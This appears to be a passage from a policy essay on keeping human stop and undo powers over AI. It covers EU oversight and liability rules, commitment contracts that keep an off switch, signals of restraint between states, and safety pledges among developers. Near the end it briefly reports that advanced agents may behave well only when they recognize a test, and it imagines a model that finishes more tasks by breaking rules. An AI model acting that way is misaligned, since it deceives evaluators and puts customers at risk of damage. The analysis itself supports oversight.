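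The new law also exempts systems already on the market when the duty begins, unless their design later changes significantly. Once a supplier has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling the same model. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to private employers without meeting Article 14, while one that launches a month later could not. The exemption is less valuable for AI that needs frequent redesign. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if they were already on the market.

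A large competitor can't avoid the duty just by being foreign, because the Act applies globally to companies that place AI on the EU market, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. But it can stay out of the EU market or sell a separate version there. Suppose a firm makes a quarter of its €1 billion in sales in the EU, and human oversight costs 2% of sales. Oversight would cost €20 million everywhere or €5 million in the EU alone, so the firm will keep it everywhere only if running two versions would cost more than €15 million. Firms will probably keep a software stop button in other countries, because removing it saves almost nothing, but they probably won't keep paid reviewers there.

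Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes a different duty, which is to limit how many steps an agent may take in a row without human involvement. If experience shows that sequences of a certain length are very safe, regulators could allow slightly longer ones. The limit would be easier to check than the quality of someone's oversight. But it would restrict a thousand reversible file edits more than one irreversible payment, and a firm could evade it by having someone press "continue" without looking.

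### Fourteen days to cancel

Under another EU rule, consumers can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. Since June 19, 2026, a directive adopted in 2023 has required businesses that sell to consumers through a website or app to provide a clearly labeled online function for canceling. Someone whose shopping agent buys the wrong printer can cancel the order about as easily as the agent placed it.

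The right doesn't cover businesses, custom-made goods, hotel bookings for fixed dates, or digital content that the buyer has agreed to receive immediately. A seller could try to evade it by describing ordinary goods as custom-made or by hiding the cancellation function in a menu, although the directive requires the function to be prominent.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out that sellers may resist rollback because they can't predict demand when cancellation rates vary widely. They suggest that governments could intervene if the benefits outweigh this burden, as the United States did with disputed card payments.

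AI agents could increase the burden. Suppose a shop earns €10 on each sale and loses €6 on each return. It makes money as long as customers return fewer than 62.5% of the items they order. If shopping agents routinely order three sizes and send two back, they will return 67%, and the shop will lose money. It could discourage this by making customers pay the return postage, which EU law allows.

The right also applies to foreign sellers that target EU consumers. A large marketplace that refused to comply would be an obvious one for regulators to pursue, but a small shop with no European office could ignore a refund order. European shops would then bear a burden that the foreign shop escaped, unless the card company took the money back.

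### Paying for harm that nobody can reverse

When nobody can reverse a harm, the law can still make someone pay for it. A revised EU directive on product liability treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that enter the market after December 9, 2026. If a defect injures someone, damages their property or destroys their data, the manufacturer owes compensation even if it wasn't careless. A court can presume a defect when the technology makes one too difficult to prove. But only individuals can claim, and not for data they use professionally, so the directive wouldn't have helped PocketOS. Businesses mostly have to rely on their contracts, which often cap what the supplier owes.

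Contractual caps on damages weaken a supplier's incentive to keep rollback. Suppose an AI agent makes one serious mistake a year, which costs a customer €100,000 if nobody reverses it and €5,000 if the supplier quickly restores the data. A supplier that must cover the whole loss would pay up to €95,000 a year for rollback. If its contract caps damages at €10,000, rollback is worth only €5,000 a year to it.

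A firm can also put its riskiest agents in a subsidiary that has little money to lose. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring insurance or a deposit. For harms too large for anyone to pay for, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose one accident in 1,000 would be a €10 billion catastrophe. Charging about €10 million extra for each of the other 999 would make firms pay for the danger in advance. But courts would have to estimate the odds of a catastrophe that had never happened.

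If a large manufacturer has no presence in the EU, the directive lets victims claim from the importer instead. A country that refuses to hold its own companies liable is a bigger problem, because those companies can still impose risks on everyone else. Liability also does little to restrain a government that uses AI itself, since governments are hard to sue over military decisions.

### A fixed price and an off switch

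A firm that still wants to commit itself in a negotiation can sometimes do so without giving up its general power to stop its AI. In Schelling's example, a house is worth $15,000 to the seller and $20,000 to the buyer. Suppose the seller tells an AI agent to accept nothing below $19,000. Chan and colleagues warn that a commitment built into an agent may fail because the user can shut the agent down. A buyer who knows this can offer $16,000 and wait for the seller to shut it down.

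The seller can solve this by committing to the price rather than to the agent, with a bet like the buyer's in Schelling's example. The seller signs a contract to forfeit $5,000 to an outsider if the house goes to this buyer for less than $19,000 within 30 days, whether the agent or a person makes the sale. The seller can still switch off a malfunctioning agent at any moment, but that would stop the sale rather than lower the price. The buyer therefore has as much reason to believe the commitment as if the agent had no off switch, provided the outsider won't take a bribe to cancel the contract.

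This works because the seller can keep the commitment by doing nothing. If an agent threatens to do something that would hurt both sides, its owner would back down by switching it off. The owner could promise to pay a penalty for switching it off, but the penalty would have to exceed what the owner saves by backing down. In the game of chicken, that saving was 9 points. For a nuclear threat, no contract could impose a large enough penalty.

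A commitment to keep producing falls between these cases. In the quantity contest, firm A earned 1,750 by committing to make at least 50 units, compared with 1,600 without a commitment. If an AI runs A's factory, switching it off reduces output, which is what B hopes for. But A can promise to pay a penalty of 110 whenever its output falls below 50, whatever the reason. The penalty is large enough to deter A from cutting output, because if B makes 40, A would gain only 100, before the penalty, by going from 50 to 40.

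Suppose the firms repeat this contest every month, and a real malfunction forces A to stop the AI in one month out of 50. The penalty then costs A about 2 a month on average, plus lost sales, while the commitment brings in 150. A doesn't have to convince anyone that the malfunction was real. If its staff can run the factory by hand, A may not have to pay the penalty at all, so a good fallback makes this commitment easier to keep.

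Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers other ways to limit commitments, including expiry dates, caps on what people can stake, and terms that cancel a deal if it was clearly unwise when made. The other side can exploit each of these limits. For example, a house buyer who expects to pay $17,500 after the 30 days will wait unless the delay costs more than $1,500.

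A firm can use narrow commitments even if a powerful rival refuses to limit itself in the same way. If the rival has irrevocably bound itself to an incompatible demand, the two will not reach a deal. But the firm can still switch off its agent, and after 30 days it is free to negotiate again.

### Restraint that a rival can believe

Some commitments are meant to reassure a rival rather than make it yield. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) imagine that the United States seems likely to develop AI that would let it overpower any other country. They think such AI may not be technically possible, but other governments might fear it enough to attack first. The United States would then be safer if it could convince them that it would not threaten their survival.

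Fearon described two kinds of costly signal, tying hands and sinking costs, and Patell and Guest consider two more. The table sorts all four by when the country incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the country does later.

| Signal | When the country pays | Does the cost depend on keeping the promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands, such as a public promise | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks the promise |
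| Sunk costs, such as spending money now | Now | No |
| Installment costs, such as maintaining a base | Later | No |
| Reducible costs, such as a deposit | Now | Yes, it recovers the money by keeping the promise |

A country's sacrifice to reassure a rival has to depend on what the country then does. Suppose each side would lose 30 in a war, and an aggressive United States would gain 60 by overpowering its rival. If it can keep the rival from attacking by giving up 20 as a gesture of goodwill, it will do so, then overpower the rival and finish 40 ahead. A peaceful United States would also give up 20 to avoid a war, so the rival learns nothing from the gesture. Now suppose the United States will forfeit 70 if it breaks its promise not to attack. Even an aggressive government would lose 10 by attacking, so the rival is safe whichever kind of government it faces.

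But the forfeit has to keep its value. Patell and Guest warn that a sum that looks enormous today may seem trivial to a country that powerful AI has made rich. If the 70 came to feel like 30, the aggressive government would attack. Leaders and their aims can also change, so a sincere promise today may not reassure anyone about the next government.

One proposal is to keep many of America's AI chips in another country. The United States could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Americans could still stop or correct their own AI, although an aggressive US government might try to take the chips back by force.

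Patell and Guest also discuss *foreclosure guarantees*, which would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to overpower others. For example, it could build only AI systems that refuse to help it do so. Developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably, and rivals would have to check the systems they know about and look for secret ones. Each system would also have to pass the restriction on to any successor it helped to build. Patell and Guest point out that this would probably mean suppressing people's ability to change an AI's goals, which many researchers consider essential for preventing accidents. A country that reassured its rivals this way would therefore probably give up part of its own undo.

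Partial reassurance may be enough. If the rival would lose 100 by being overpowered and 30 by fighting a war, it gains from attacking first only if it thinks its chance of being overpowered is above 30%. Measures that lower its estimate from 40% to 25% would prevent the war without proving that the rival is safe.

A promise to keep an undo is in some ways easier to check than a promise to have none. An auditor can order a company to stop an AI system and see whether it stops, but nobody can prove that there is no hidden override. If a tenth of a company's systems had no working stop, an auditor who tested 20 at random would have an 88% chance of finding at least one of them. But the auditor can test only the systems on the company's list. A company can strengthen its promise by letting an outsider control the undo, as when a hosting provider delays every deletion and doesn't let customers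 skip the delay.

Patell and Guest consider only what the United States could do alone and leave agreements between countries to future research. American restraint might calm a frightened rival, but it wouldn't stop an ambitious one from building the same AI without restraint.

Forethought examines when two great powers would prefer a binding agreement to share future resources over racing for them. Suppose the winner of a race would control 10,000 units and the loser 1, and each power values every tenfold increase equally. With even odds, each would value racing the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so both should prefer an even split of about 5,000 each. A power with a 95% chance of winning would refuse an even split, but it should accept anything above about 6,300. A confident state may therefore stay out unless the other offers it better terms. It might also break the agreement once it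 was far enough ahead, so Forethought suggests that both sides grow in step, so that neither can ever win by breaking the agreement once.

### Pledges with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models what happens when developers can choose whether to bind themselves to safety. Two developers race for a prize of 10,000, which takes 100 rounds of careful work to reach. Skipping precautions saves a small cost each round and makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, but a disaster may then wipe out everything it gained. With a 60% chance of disaster, the model's formulas give these average payoffs per round, with developer A's first.

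| | B takes precautions | B skips them |
|---|---|---|
| A takes precautions | 51, 51 | 1, 61 |
| A skips them | 61, 1 | 31, 31 |

With these payoffs, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma. At this speed advantage, individual and shared interests conflict in the model when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Below that range, the developers are collectively better off if both skip precautions. Above it, they tend to take precautions without outside pressure.

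Han and colleagues then let developers pledge to take precautions. A pledge takes effect only if both developers make it, and either the other developer or an institution can penalize one that breaks it by slowing it down. A developer that refuses to pledge faces no penalty, but developers willing to pledge skip precautions when racing against it. It therefore gets a payoff of 31, while two developers that keep their pledges get 51 each, minus any cost of making the pledge. Successful strategies spread because other developers copy them.

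In simulations with 100 developers, pledges led to more safety than penalties alone in the middle range, especially when punishing someone took a lot of resources. Pledges also avoided what Han and colleagues call over-regulation, where penalties for everyone discourage risks that are worth taking. But when penalties were too weak, some developers pledged and then cheated.

The model assumes that developers can see when someone has broken a pledge, which is difficult if the pledge is to keep a working human override. It also assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, so in the model skipping precautions is best for everyone even when the chance of disaster is 30%. That conclusion would be badly wrong if a disaster could harm millions of bystanders.

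If a large developer refuses to pledge, the others protect themselves by becoming as reckless as it is. In the model, they can be reckless in one race and careful in another, because every race has only two participants. A real AI company usually competes against all its rivals with the same AI system, so one holdout could lead everyone to abandon precautions. Han and colleagues leave pledges among larger groups to future work.

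### A standard that one company sets itself

A company can also adopt a standard by itself. In Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman promised to stop developing any system with "the potential to run away from us." Microsoft could turn this pledge into a code of conduct that requires its models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

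Such a code would protect people's ability to interrupt an AI against interference by the AI. It wouldn't ensure that anyone was watching, that the action was reversible, or that staff could take over. Outsiders could test whether a released model stops when told to, but Osogami warns that advanced agents may recognize a test and behave well only during it. If Microsoft adopted the code on its own, the company could rewrite it at any time and would face no penalty for breaking it like those in Han and colleagues' model.

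Following the rules could make Microsoft's models look worse. Suppose its model finishes 95 tasks out of 100, while a rival's finishes 98 by breaking a rule in three of them. If each broken rule has a 5% chance of causing damage worth 100 tasks, the customer gains three tasks but loses the equivalent of 15 on average. Microsoft's model is much better, but a customer who compares only the number of finished tasks will choose the rival's.

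If a large competitor ignored such a standard, Microsoft would lose these customers and might be tempted to relax its code. Big buyers such as governments, banks and hospitals could reduce that temptation, without waiting for a law, by refusing to buy models that don't reliably accept shutdown. The competitor would then have to meet the standard or lose their business.
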